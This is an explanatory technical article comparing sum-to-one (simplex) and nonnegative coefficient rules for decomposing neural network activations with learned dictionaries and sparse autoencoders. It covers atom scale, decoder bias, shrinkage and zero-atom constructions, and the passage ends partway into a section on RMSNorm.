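# Sum-to-one versus nonnegative coefficients for decomposing neural network activations

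## Activations, dictionaries and the two rules for coefficients

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes in terms that people can follow. Much of their work is on activations, the lists of numbers that a network produces between its input and output. A common method writes each activation as a combination of learned vectors, in the hope that each vector stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a dog's ear. Most current tools let the coefficients in this combination take any value from zero up. Some older methods and a few recent ones also require the coefficients to sum to one, so that each is a fraction of a whole. This extra condition changes which activations the learned vectors can rebuild and what a coefficient of 0.3 means.

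### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, x. Many image models do the same for each small patch of a picture. In the MLP layers, which make up a large part of most language models, each entry of x is the output of one unit, called a neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, so each token's activation in that layer has 512 entries.

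A single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input, so we often can't read an activation by collecting the inputs that drive each neuron to high values and naming what they share. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in the older image model Inception v1 that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

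The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with French text along (1, 0), legal language along (0, 1) and dates along (1, 1). A value of 1 on the first neuron fits both French text and dates, so the second neuron's value is needed to tell them apart. Even then, (1, 1) could be a date or a French legal text. The scheme works only if few features are present at once, so that the simplest reading is usually right. If networks do store features this way, a search for features should look for directions across many neurons and prefer explanations that use few features.

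In late 2026 several researchers disputed how often neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the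 Gemma 3 family, the fraction of neurons that a model must keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold, so a person has more neurons to examine in the bigger models.

There is therefore still a case for decomposing activations, though it is weaker than it seemed in 2023. Tigges and colleagues find that some neurons really are polysemantic. Researchers also want to interpret the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output, and findings about MLP neurons do not directly apply to it.

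### Writing an activation as Dz plus an error

A dictionary is a set of s learned vectors, its atoms d₁, …, d_s, which stay the same for every activation. Side by side as columns they form a matrix D. The code z is the list of s coefficients for one particular activation:

x = Dz + e = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_s d_s + e

The vector e is the error, whatever the atoms fail to rebuild. Its squared length, ‖x − Dz‖², is the usual measure of fit.

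According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) takes this wording from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by writing an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list language models that place the days of the week on a circle and a recurrent network that encodes token position in concentric layers. Several atoms together can approximate a circle, but then no single coefficient represents the day.

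When there are more atoms than neurons and the atoms span the space, infinitely many codes rebuild any given activation exactly, and the restrictions on z determine which of them the researcher sees. Bricken and colleagues, for example, concentrated on 4,096 atoms for their 512 neurons. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes several familiar methods as one minimisation of squared error under different restrictions. K-means clustering permits only codes with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis allows coefficients of either sign but keeps its atoms at right angles to one another.

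### Why the coefficients should not be negative

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires the data, the atoms and the codes to be nonnegative. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, trace its popularity to a 1999 experiment by Lee and Seung on photographs of faces, where the atoms were noses, ears and eyes. When Fu and colleagues ran NMF with 49 atoms on 13,232 face images, the atoms were again parts of faces, and each face was a sum of a few of them.

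A nonnegative code is readable because its parts add and do not cancel. With signed coefficients, a code can describe the activation (0, 1) as (1, 1) minus (1, 0). Both of these atoms extend along the first axis, where the activation is zero, so someone reading the code would look for two things that are not there. A nonnegative code cannot subtract, so the dictionary needs atoms that look more like (0, 1) to rebuild it.

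Nonnegative coefficients fully prevent atoms from cancelling each other only when the atoms have no negative entries either. For example, atoms (1, 1) and (−1, 0), each with coefficient 1, add up to (0, 1). The autoencoders described below never subtract an atom, but they permit atoms with negative entries, so one atom can still cancel part of another. Nonnegative coefficients also require two atoms for a feature with two opposite ends, such as positive and negative sentiment along one line, where a signed code would need one.

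In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) applied NMF to image classifiers, an approach known as concept factorization. They cut images into crops, record the activations at a layer whose outputs are never negative, and factor the resulting matrix. For a new image, they keep the atoms fixed and search for the nonnegative code with the smallest squared error. For the class "chain saw", two of the atoms seemed to correspond to parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, and the other four to a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

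### Sparse autoencoders

Solving a fresh optimisation problem for every activation becomes expensive over billions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the code in one pass through a small network with one hidden layer. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write it as

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b_d  (decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a bias b_e and applies a function g that removes negative values. The decoder sums the atoms, weighted by the coefficients in the code, and adds a bias b_d, a vector that is the same for every activation, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights, the atoms and both biases until the squared error is small and the code is sparse, meaning few of its entries are nonzero. In the basic version, a penalty on the sum of the coefficients makes the code sparse.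 Many SAEs also fix the length of each atom at one so that all information about scale is in the code, as *PhysSAE* (2026) explains for its own design.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this type on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 atoms. They had also tried classic dictionary-learning methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it scales and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot use.

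The common variants differ in g. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps only the k largest values, where the researcher picks k. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and keeps larger values as they are.

### The positive orthant and the simplex

All three functions return codes with no negative entry and no other condition on their sum. The set of such codes is the positive orthant:

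{ z ∈ ℝˢ : zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i }

The simplex adds one equation:

{ z ∈ ℝˢ : zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and z₁ + z₂ + … + z_s = 1 }

Under the orthant rule, a coefficient measures strength and can be any nonnegative number. The simplex rule also requires the coefficients to sum to one, which makes each coefficient a share of the total.

According to Fu and colleagues, nonnegative codes reach every point of a cone that starts at the origin and spreads out between the atoms, while sum-to-one codes reach only the atoms' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. If x lies in the cone, so do 2x and 100x. The convex hull is bounded however many atoms there are. For two atoms it is the line segment between them, and for three it is normally a triangle.

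With nonnegative coefficients, a decoder bias moves the tip of the cone from the origin to b_d, which the atoms alone cannot do. The bias is redundant under the simplex rule because the coefficients sum to one, so Dz + b_d equals the same combination of the shifted atoms dᵢ + b_d.

A case in the plane shows the difference. Take the atoms (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation (3, 1). The cone is the whole quarter of the plane without negative coordinates, and the code (1, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly. A simplex code has the form (a, 1 − a) and gives the point (3a, 1 − a), which always lies on the segment between the atoms. Its squared error is

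(3 − 3a)² + (1 − (1 − a))² = 9(1 − a)² + a²

The derivative, −18(1 − a) + 2a, is zero at a = 0.9, so the best simplex code is (0.9, 0.1). It gives (2.7, 0.1), with a squared error of 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9.

Nearly all of that error comes from the shorter atom. The activation contains one unit of (0, 1), but the reconstruction contains only a tenth of a unit. The direction is also wrong, because the activation points about 18 degrees above the horizontal axis and the reconstruction about 2. The code (0.5, 0.5) would give the right direction at half the length, but its squared error is 2.5, so minimising squared error rules it out. Longer atoms would solve the problem for this one point. With (6, 0) and (0, 2), the code (0.5, 0.5) gives exactly (3, 1).

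Every simplex code is also an orthant code, so with the same dictionary, the best simplex code can match the best orthant code on squared error but can't beat it. An argument for the simplex has to rest on something else, such as the atoms that training finds under that rule or a need to read the coefficients as shares.

### Who uses which rule

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and concept factorization all use nonnegative coefficients. Hindupur and colleagues show that ReLU maps a vector to the nearest vector with no negative entries, and TopK maps it to the nearest such vector with at most k nonzero entries.

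The simplex constraint has long been used outside neural networks. In remote sensing, as Fu and colleagues describe, the standard model treats the light spectrum of one pixel as a mixture of the spectra of pure materials. Each coefficient is the proportion of one material in the pixel, so the coefficients sum to one. A neural network's activation has no obvious whole to divide into proportions, so applying the sum-to-one rule to it requires a justification.

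Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in the 1990s, uses sum-to-one codes with atoms that are themselves weighted averages of data points. K-Deep Simplex, a dictionary-learning method, also uses sum-to-one codes and adds a preference for atoms close to the activation. Hindupur and colleagues built on K-Deep Simplex for SpaDE, an SAE whose encoder ends in sparsemax, a function that returns a point of the simplex. The Sparsemax SAE in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) is a newer related method. The Archetypal SAE of Fel, Lubana and colleagues belongs with the nonnegative methods, because its codes can come from TopK or JumpReLU and don't have to sum to one. It uses sum-to-one weights only to build its atoms from data.

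### The order of the decisions

Someone choosing between the rules does best to start with the length of the atoms, because a coefficient has no definite meaning until the scale is fixed. The next question is whether an activation's size carries information that the analysis must keep. If it does, a plain simplex code may lose that information, as it did for (3, 1). The remaining questions are whether strengths or shares fit the purpose, and whether one total is enough for an activation that may hold several unrelated mixtures.

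With those answers, the researcher needs a way to find codes for a given dictionary, then a way to learn the dictionary and check that a second training run arrives at similar atoms. After training a version under each rule, the researcher can compare the two on the same activations. The last test is to change a coefficient and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected from its label.

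## Fixing the scale of atoms and coefficients

A reconstruction Dz depends on the product of each atom and its coefficient, and it leaves open how the size of that product divides between the two. For any positive number c,

(c·dᵢ)(zᵢ/c) = dᵢzᵢ

so making an atom c times longer and its coefficient c times smaller changes nothing in Dz. The atom (3, 4) with coefficient 2 contributes (6, 8) to the reconstruction. The atom (300, 400) with coefficient 0.02 also contributes (6, 8). An SAE can move from the first version to the second by dividing that atom's encoder weights and encoder bias by 100, because ReLU turns an input a hundredth as large into an output a hundredth as large.

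Both versions have the same squared error, but they differ in the penalty meant to make the code sparse. In the basic SAE this is the L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + … + z_s), where the researcher picks the weight λ. Lengthening the atom cuts its part of the penalty from 2λ to 0.02λ without changing the number of nonzero entries in the code. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, note that the penalty can become arbitrarily small this way, so training can lower it by lengthening atoms without making the codes any sparser. The problem predates interpretability research on language models. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes a "scale ambiguity" in L1-penalised autoencoders and proposes decoder weights of length one to fix it.

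Coefficients of different atoms also stop being comparable. Suppose a second atom has length 0.1 and coefficient 20. It contributes a vector of length 2, while (3, 4) with coefficient 2 contributes one of length 10. Someone who sorts the code by coefficient would rank the second atom above (3, 4) because its coefficient is ten times as large, although its contribution is a fifth as large.

TopK has no penalty on the coefficients, but it keeps only the k largest, so the scale of the atoms still matters. Suppose k is 1 and a competing atom has coefficient 1. TopK keeps the atom (3, 4) when its coefficient is 2. If we enlarge the atom to (300, 400), the same contribution needs a coefficient of only 0.02, and TopK drops the atom.

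### Atoms of length one

Bricken and colleagues gave every atom length 1. In the example, the atom becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficient becomes 10, the length of the contribution (6, 8). Every coefficient is now the length of its contribution in the units of the activation, so sorting by coefficient sorts the contributions by size.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They kept atoms at this length by dividing each atom by its length after every update. Before each update, they also removed the part of the gradient parallel to the atom. That part could only change the atom's length, which the division would undo, but leaving it in would distort later steps because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps running averages of past gradients. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same two steps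 for its SAEs.

Some formulations only require each atom's length to be at most one. Hindupur and colleagues write sparse coding, the classical problem behind SAEs, in this form. With an L1 penalty, this limit is enough to fix the scale. If an atom has length 0.5 and coefficient 4, doubling the length and halving the coefficient lowers the penalty without changing the error, so any atom in use grows until it reaches length one. Without such a penalty, an atom can stay short, and its scale remains ambiguous below the limit. The same is true of the Archetypal SAE, whose atoms are weighted averages of data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, list bounded atom lengths among its advantages, but a bound does not fix an atom's length.

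Giving atoms unit length also does not fix the scale of the activations. McDougall and colleagues report that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. During training, they divide all activations from one place by a single number so that the mean squared length is one, and afterwards they rescale the SAE to accept raw activations. A coefficient of 10 may then account for most of an activation at one layer but little of an activation at another, so comparing coefficients across layers also requires dividing them by the typical activation length at each layer.

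### Weighting the penalty by atom length

The other common remedy leaves the atoms free and changes the penalty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's interpretability team replaced the L1 penalty with

λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + z_s‖d_s‖)

The sum in brackets is 2 × 5 = 10 for the atom (3, 4) with coefficient 2, and 0.02 × 500 = 10 for the atom (300, 400) with coefficient 0.02. Lengthening the atom and shrinking its coefficient to match doesn't reduce the sum, so the team could drop the length constraint. They believed this was the most important change since the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, though they had not tested every change separately. Brzozowski and Chung use the weighted penalty throughout *Aligned Training* and add that it avoids the careful coordination with Adam that unit-length atoms require.

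In an SAE trained this way, the size of atom i's contribution is still zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, not zᵢ alone. To simplify analysis, Anthropic converts the SAE after training by dividing each atom by its length and multiplying its encoder weights and encoder bias by the same length. This leaves the reconstructions unchanged, and each coefficient then gives the size of its atom's contribution directly, as in an SAE trained with unit-length atoms.

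The conversion is exact for ReLU. JumpReLU also requires multiplying each atom's threshold by the atom's length. With TopK, the conversion can change the result, because multiplying coefficients by different lengths can change which k are largest. When Anthropic later replicated results on TopK SAEs, it did not use free atom lengths.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

*Aligned Training* proposes another constraint, which looks as if it should fix the scale. Each atom dᵢ has a matching encoder row wᵢ, the weights that multiply the activation to give the atom's score. Brzozowski and Chung require the inner product wᵢ·dᵢ to equal one. They take an unconstrained trainable vector aᵢ and add the right multiple of the atom:

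wᵢ = aᵢ + αᵢdᵢ, with αᵢ = (1 − aᵢ·dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²

The constraint w·d = 1 comes from the case of an SAE with one atom and no biases that must reconstruct x = a·d exactly. The encoder gives the coefficient w·x = a(w·d), which must equal a, so w·d must be one. With this constraint, the encoder returns the correct coefficient when an atom occurs alone.

Requiring the inner product of d and w to be one does not determine the atom's length. If d becomes 100 times longer and w becomes 100 times shorter, their inner product is still one. Brzozowski and Chung note this and give it as their reason for choosing the inner product. They keep the norm-weighted penalty to deal with scale. The following table applies the hundredfold change to the running example, with λ = 1.

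| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Atom | (3, 4) | (300, 400) |
| Encoder row | (0.12, 0.16) | (0.0012, 0.0016) |
| Coefficient for the activation (6, 8) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reconstruction | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 0.02 |
| Norm-weighted penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Encoder row times atom | 1 | 1 |

The constraint has other benefits. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 atoms, about 20% of the atoms never became active. Aligned training brought this close to zero and improved reconstruction. These results come from two fairly small language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

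### What current SAEs do

Most large public SAE releases no longer use the L1 penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Llama Scope, both generations of Gemma Scope, Qwen-Scope and its own SAEs for Qwen3, all of which use TopK or JumpReLU. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, each code keeps its 50 or 100 largest coefficients.

Researchers still use unit-length atoms in SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty that first made them necessary. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) train TopK SAEs on reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty and hold every atom at length one. They do this so that atoms encode only directions and coefficients are comparable across features and training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also resets the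 atoms of its TopK SAEs to length one after every update.

Anthropic still trains SAEs with free atom lengths. The setup in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ and rescales the atoms to length one after training. Researchers therefore normally read coefficients for unit-length atoms, whether the lengths are fixed during or after training. With a downloaded SAE, it is worth computing the atom lengths before comparing coefficients. If the lengths differ, multiplying each coefficient by its atom's length puts the coefficients on the same scale.

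### How the simplex fixes the scale

Sum-to-one codes need no rule about atom length, provided the codes are varied enough. Suppose a dictionary and a set of simplex codes rebuild the data, and someone multiplies each atom dᵢ by a positive number cᵢ. To keep the reconstructions, each coefficient zᵢ must become zᵢ/cᵢ. The new codes are allowed only if they also sum to one:

z₁/c₁ + … + z_s/c_s = 1 for every code z in the data

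The old codes satisfy z₁ + … + z_s = 1. Subtracting gives

(1/c₁ − 1)z₁ + … + (1/c_s − 1)z_s = 0 for every code z in the data

The vector with entries 1/cᵢ − 1 is thus orthogonal to every code. If the codes span ℝˢ, meaning that s of them are linearly independent, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so every cᵢ equals 1 and no rescaling is possible.

The condition is easiest to meet when each atom reconstructs some activation by itself, with a coefficient of 1 and all other coefficients 0. The condition fails if an atom is never used, because its length then has no effect on the reconstructions. It also fails if two atoms always appear in equal shares. For example, if the only codes are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), multiplying the first coefficient by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). These codes still sum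 to one, and dividing the first atom by 1.5 and doubling the second keeps the reconstructions the same.

Fixing the scale doesn't make the dictionary unique. Under either rule, renumbering the atoms leaves the reconstructions unchanged, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their atoms first. Atoms can sometimes be mixed as well. For example, if two atoms lie on a line at 0 and 10 and all the data lie between 4 and 6, atoms at 2 and 8 with sum-to-one coefficients reconstruct the data equally well, but the right-hand atom's coefficient for the activation 4 drops from 0.4 to 1/3. More generally, an invertible matrix M can be used to replace each code z with Mz and the dictionary D with DM⁻¹, provided that each column of M sums to one and no code in the data gets a negative entry. Unit-length atoms with nonnegative codes can also be mixed. How much this matters depends on the data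 and on how training chooses among the possible dictionaries.

### Where the origin lies

Simplex codes are also indifferent to the origin of the activation space. Add the same vector t to every activation and every atom. Because the shares sum to one,

z₁(d₁ + t) + … + z_s(d_s + t) = Dz + t

The reconstruction shifts by the same amount as the activation, so each possible code's error stays the same. The best code therefore also stays the same, which is why simplex codes don't need a decoder bias.

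Under the orthant rule, the sum on the left equals Dz plus t times the total of the coefficients, which can be any nonnegative number. In the earlier example, the atoms are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation (3, 1) has the orthant code (1, 1). Adding (10, 0) to both atoms and the activation gives the atoms (13, 0) and (10, 1) and the activation (13, 1). The second coefficient is still 1, but the first must now be 3/13, or about 0.23. The best simplex code is (0.9, 0.1) both before and after the shift, with the same squared error of 0.9. A decoder bias of (10, 0) would let the SAE keep its original atoms and orthant code.

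The bias b_d of an ordinary SAE is thus the zero point for measuring a feature's strength. With a single atom of length one and an activation 12 units along it, the strength is 12 if the bias is zero and 2 if the bias is 10 units along the same line. If the activation moves to 14 units, the strength rises by a sixth in the first case and doubles in the second. A claim that a feature is "twice as strong" on one token as on another is therefore always relative to b_d.

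Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder bias b_d from each activation before the encoder and add it back after the decoder, which amounts to choosing a new origin. McDougall and colleagues subtract it during training and afterwards merge the subtraction into the encoder's bias. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* subtract both a vector μ and a learned decoder bias.

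The choice of origin matters because activations often lie well away from zero. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia 160M into clusters and compared the directions of the cluster centres. The centres' average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.362. Subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. For the image model DINOv2, the same step reduced it from 0.298 to about zero.

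The lengths and directions of atoms also depend on the origin. This is harmless for a simplex dictionary as long as the researcher treats its atoms as points and compares the distances between them, because shifting the origin doesn't change those distances. To describe one of these atoms as a direction, the researcher has to choose an origin first, and the data mean is a reasonable choice.

### Shrinkage

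Once unit-length atoms or a weighted penalty have closed off the escape through longer atoms, the L1 penalty does produce sparse codes. It also makes the coefficients too small. Consider an activation that consists of one unit-length atom at true strength a, so x = a·d. A reconstruction with coefficient z has squared error (a − z)², and training minimises

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, this value of z is negative, so the best permitted value is zero. With λ = 1, a true strength of 4 becomes 3.5, and a true strength of 0.4 becomes 0.

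The penalty is meant to turn 0.4 into 0, but it also reduces 4 to 3.5, an unwanted side effect called shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) credits the term to Wright and Sharkey. Every surviving strength loses the same amount, so weaker features lose a larger fraction and the ratios between strengths change. For example, true strengths of 4 and 1 become 3.5 and 0.5, so a feature four times as strong as another looks seven times as strong. This calculation treats each atom separately, which is exact when the atoms in use are at right angles to each other.

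Weighting the penalty by atom length gives the same shortfall. If r = z‖d‖ is the length of the contribution, training minimises (a − r)² + λr, and r again falls short of a by λ/2. Anthropic's 2024 update accordingly still lists shrinkage as something to improve. The relative shortfall also depends on the units of the data. If all activations double in length and λ stays the same, each strength still loses λ/2, but this is half as large a fraction of the strength. Anthropic rescales each dataset to a standard average length so that values of λ are comparable across models.

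There are two ways to measure shrinkage in a trained SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for the single factor 1/γ that, applied to all reconstructions, minimises the squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x)

An unbiased SAE has γ = 1. In the example with 4 and 3.5, γ is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The standard SAEs in that paper had γ below one, and it fell further as λ rose. Gated SAEs, which separate the choice of atoms from the estimate of their coefficients, had γ of about one. For SAEs trained on models that play board games, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* reports γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so how far γ falls below one varies a lot with the model and data.

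The other method tests the coefficients directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) freezes the dictionary and the set of atoms in each code, then searches for the nonnegative coefficients with the smallest squared error. The coefficients rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, although the error fell in both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test and finds that refitting raises the coefficients of an L1 SAE by nearly a quarter on average, which closes 91% of its reconstruction gap, but leaves the mean coefficient of the TopK SAE unchanged. TopK coefficients can therefore be inaccurate for single activations, but they are not systematically low.

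TopK avoids shrinkage because it limits the number of nonzero coefficients without penalising their size. For an atom that stays in the code, training minimises only (a − z)², so the best z is a.

JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with a fixed penalty λ for each nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Omitting an atom of strength a adds a² to the loss as squared error, while including it at full strength adds λ. With λ = 1, a strength of 4 stays at 4 because 16 is more than 1, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0 because 0.16 is less than 1.

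Anthropic's 2025 setup is a compromise between the two kinds of penalty. It penalises tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖), whose slope falls from 4 at zero to about 0.005 at zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ = 1, so the penalty hardly shrinks large strengths.

Under the simplex rule, the coefficients of every code sum to one, so the L1 penalty always equals λ. A constant penalty does not change which code is best, so it neither shrinks the coefficients nor makes any of them zero. Sparsity has to come from something else, such as an encoder that returns exact zeros or a different penalty. The norm-weighted L1 penalty is not constant, but it is a poor substitute because it favours atoms close to the origin, and the origin is arbitrary under the simplex rule.

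The penalty that SpaDE takes from K-Deep Simplex charges each share for the squared distance between the activation and a point associated with the atom. It has a bias of its own. Put atoms at 0 and 10 on a line, let these points coincide with the atoms, and take the activation 4, so that the correct share of the second atom is 0.4. If s is that share and the penalty has weight 1, the objective is

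(4 − 10s)² + 16(1 − s) + 36s

and its minimum is at s = 0.3. The nearer atom gains share at the expense of the farther one, and the reconstruction moves from 4 to 3. A simplex code is free of L1 shrinkage, but its shares are only as accurate as the method that makes them sparse.

Since TopK and JumpReLU already prevent shrinkage with ordinary nonnegative codes, shrinkage is not a good reason to switch to the simplex.

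### Unit-length atoms with simplex codes

The two ways of fixing the scale should not be combined. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. For unit-length atoms and simplex codes this means

‖Dz‖ ≤ z₁‖d₁‖ + … + z_s‖d_s‖ = z₁ + … + z_s = 1

If atoms have unit norm and their coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, no reconstruction can be longer than one. The closest possible reconstruction of the activation (6, 8) is therefore (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 81. Mixing different atoms shortens the reconstruction, so only a code that puts all its weight on one atom reaches length one. Two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 0.5 each, for example, give a vector of length 0.71. A decoder bias moves the centre of the reachable region to b_d but does not enlarge it.

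Rescaling the data to suit the atoms doesn't help much. If activations are scaled to a mean squared length of one, as in the training of Gemma Scope 2, some will be longer than one unless all have the same length. Under Anthropic's convention, the average length is the square root of the number of entries, or 48 for the 2,304 entries of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

A simplex dictionary therefore needs atoms of unrestricted length, and training has to place them far enough out to surround the data. Code written for ordinary SAEs often normalises the atoms, so adapting it to sum-to-one coefficients means switching that step off. Longer atoms let the dictionary reconstruct longer activations, but because the coefficients must sum to one, none can grow freely with the activation's length.

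## Deciding whether magnitude must be kept

Before choosing a sum-to-one code, a researcher needs to know what it would discard and whether the network uses it.

### The total and the shares

Let T be the total of a nonnegative code. If at least one coefficient is above zero, T is positive, and dividing the code by T gives a vector of shares p:

T = z₁ + … + z_s, p = z/T, so z = T·p

Dividing a nonzero orthant code by its total gives a vector of shares, p, whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one. Every such code is therefore a point of the simplex multiplied by a positive number, the code's total. For example, the codes (4, 1) and (40, 10) have totals of 5 and 50 but the same shares, (0.8, 0.2).

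You can compute the shares from the strengths, but recovering the strengths from the shares also requires their total, because shares of (0.8, 0.2) could come from strengths of (4, 1) or (40, 10). Storing the total T adds one number per activation, and the reconstruction b_d + T·Dp is then the same as with the original strengths.

### Length, total and strength

"Magnitude" can refer to the length of the whole activation, the sum of its coefficients or the strength of one feature, and these can change separately. With two perpendicular atoms of length one and no decoder bias, the codes (5, 0) and (3, 4) both give activations of length 5, but their totals are 5 and 7. The codes (3, 4) and (4, 3) give the same length and total, but the first feature is a third stronger in the second code. The gap between length and total widens as more atoms become active, and with 64 perpendicular atoms at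 equal strength, the total is eight times the length.

A decoder bias further separates the total of the coefficients from the activation's length, because the total scales the distance from b_d, not from the origin. Suppose b_d is (0, 5) and the only atom is (1, 0), so the activation is (T, 5), where T is the total. The activation points 68 degrees above the horizontal axis when T is 2 but only 14 degrees above it when T is 20, so changing the total changes the direction as well as the length. An experiment showing that a network ignores the length of its activations therefore doesn't show that the total is safe to drop.

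### Long, short and zero atoms

A simplex code can still rebuild activations of different sizes if its atoms differ in length. For example, if a short atom is at 2 and a long one is at 10 on the same line, the activation 4 has shares (0.75, 0.25) and 8 has shares (0.25, 0.75). The feature's strength is then represented by the balance between two atoms, and someone who labels atoms one at a time would find two features with the same meaning. If the short atom is at 0 instead, the long atom's shares are 0.4 and 0.8, proportional to the feature's strength. Several features can use the same zero atom.

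Hindupur and colleagues prove that one zero atom is enough to turn a whole dataset of ordinary sparse codes into simplex codes. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the largest total in the dataset, M.
2. Divide every activation and every code by M, so that no total exceeds one.
3. Add an atom equal to the zero vector and give it the missing share, 1 − T/M.

The zero atom adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the new codes reconstruct the rescaled activations just as well as the old codes reconstructed the originals. Each code gains at most one nonzero entry. Multiplying the atoms by M instead avoids rescaling the activations.

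The theorem is stated for unconstrained codes, but its proof works only if they are nonnegative. The code (2, −1) has total 1, so dividing by the total leaves the negative entry unchanged. If the largest total is 0, as it can be with a code like (1, −1), the second step divides by zero. The construction works for signed codes only if an extra atom −dᵢ is added for every atom dᵢ that occurs with a negative coefficient.

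No magnitude is lost, since the zero atom's share gives back T. However, the coefficient of any other atom is now zᵢ/M, which is a strength in new units and not a share of what the activation contains. These coefficients become hard to read when totals vary a lot. For three tokens with totals 2, 5 and 50, M is 50:

| Total | Share of the zero atom | Share of all other atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 4% |
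| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% |

An error of 0.01 in one share is an error of 0.5 in strength, a quarter of the first token's total. A fourth token with total 500 would raise the zero-atom shares of the first three tokens to 99.6%, 99% and 90%. If that token appeared only after training, its code would not fit on the simplex.

Language models produce such outliers. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the standard deviation of activation length, divided by the mean, in seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this ratio was 7% across the last tokens of different prompts and 479% across all prompt tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 8% and 140%. Much of the difference comes from the first token of a prompt, whose activation can be far longer than the rest in these model families. Excluding that token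 before computing M is an easy improvement.

The theorem shows that a simplex code of this kind exists, but training may not find it. The distance penalty from K-Deep Simplex discourages such a code. Suppose the atoms are at 0 and 50 on a line and the activation is 5, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. If the penalty's reference points coincide with the atoms, the penalty before weighting is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 2025 = 225. Adding an atom at 5 would reduce it to zero. Training with this penalty therefore favours several atoms of different lengths over one long atom and a zero atom.

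### What the next layer reads

Most modern transformers normalize the residual stream on its way into each attention or MLP sublayer. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the formula for RMSNorm, the common method in recent models. For an activation with n entries it is

RMSNorm(x) = √n · x/‖x‖ ⊙ g

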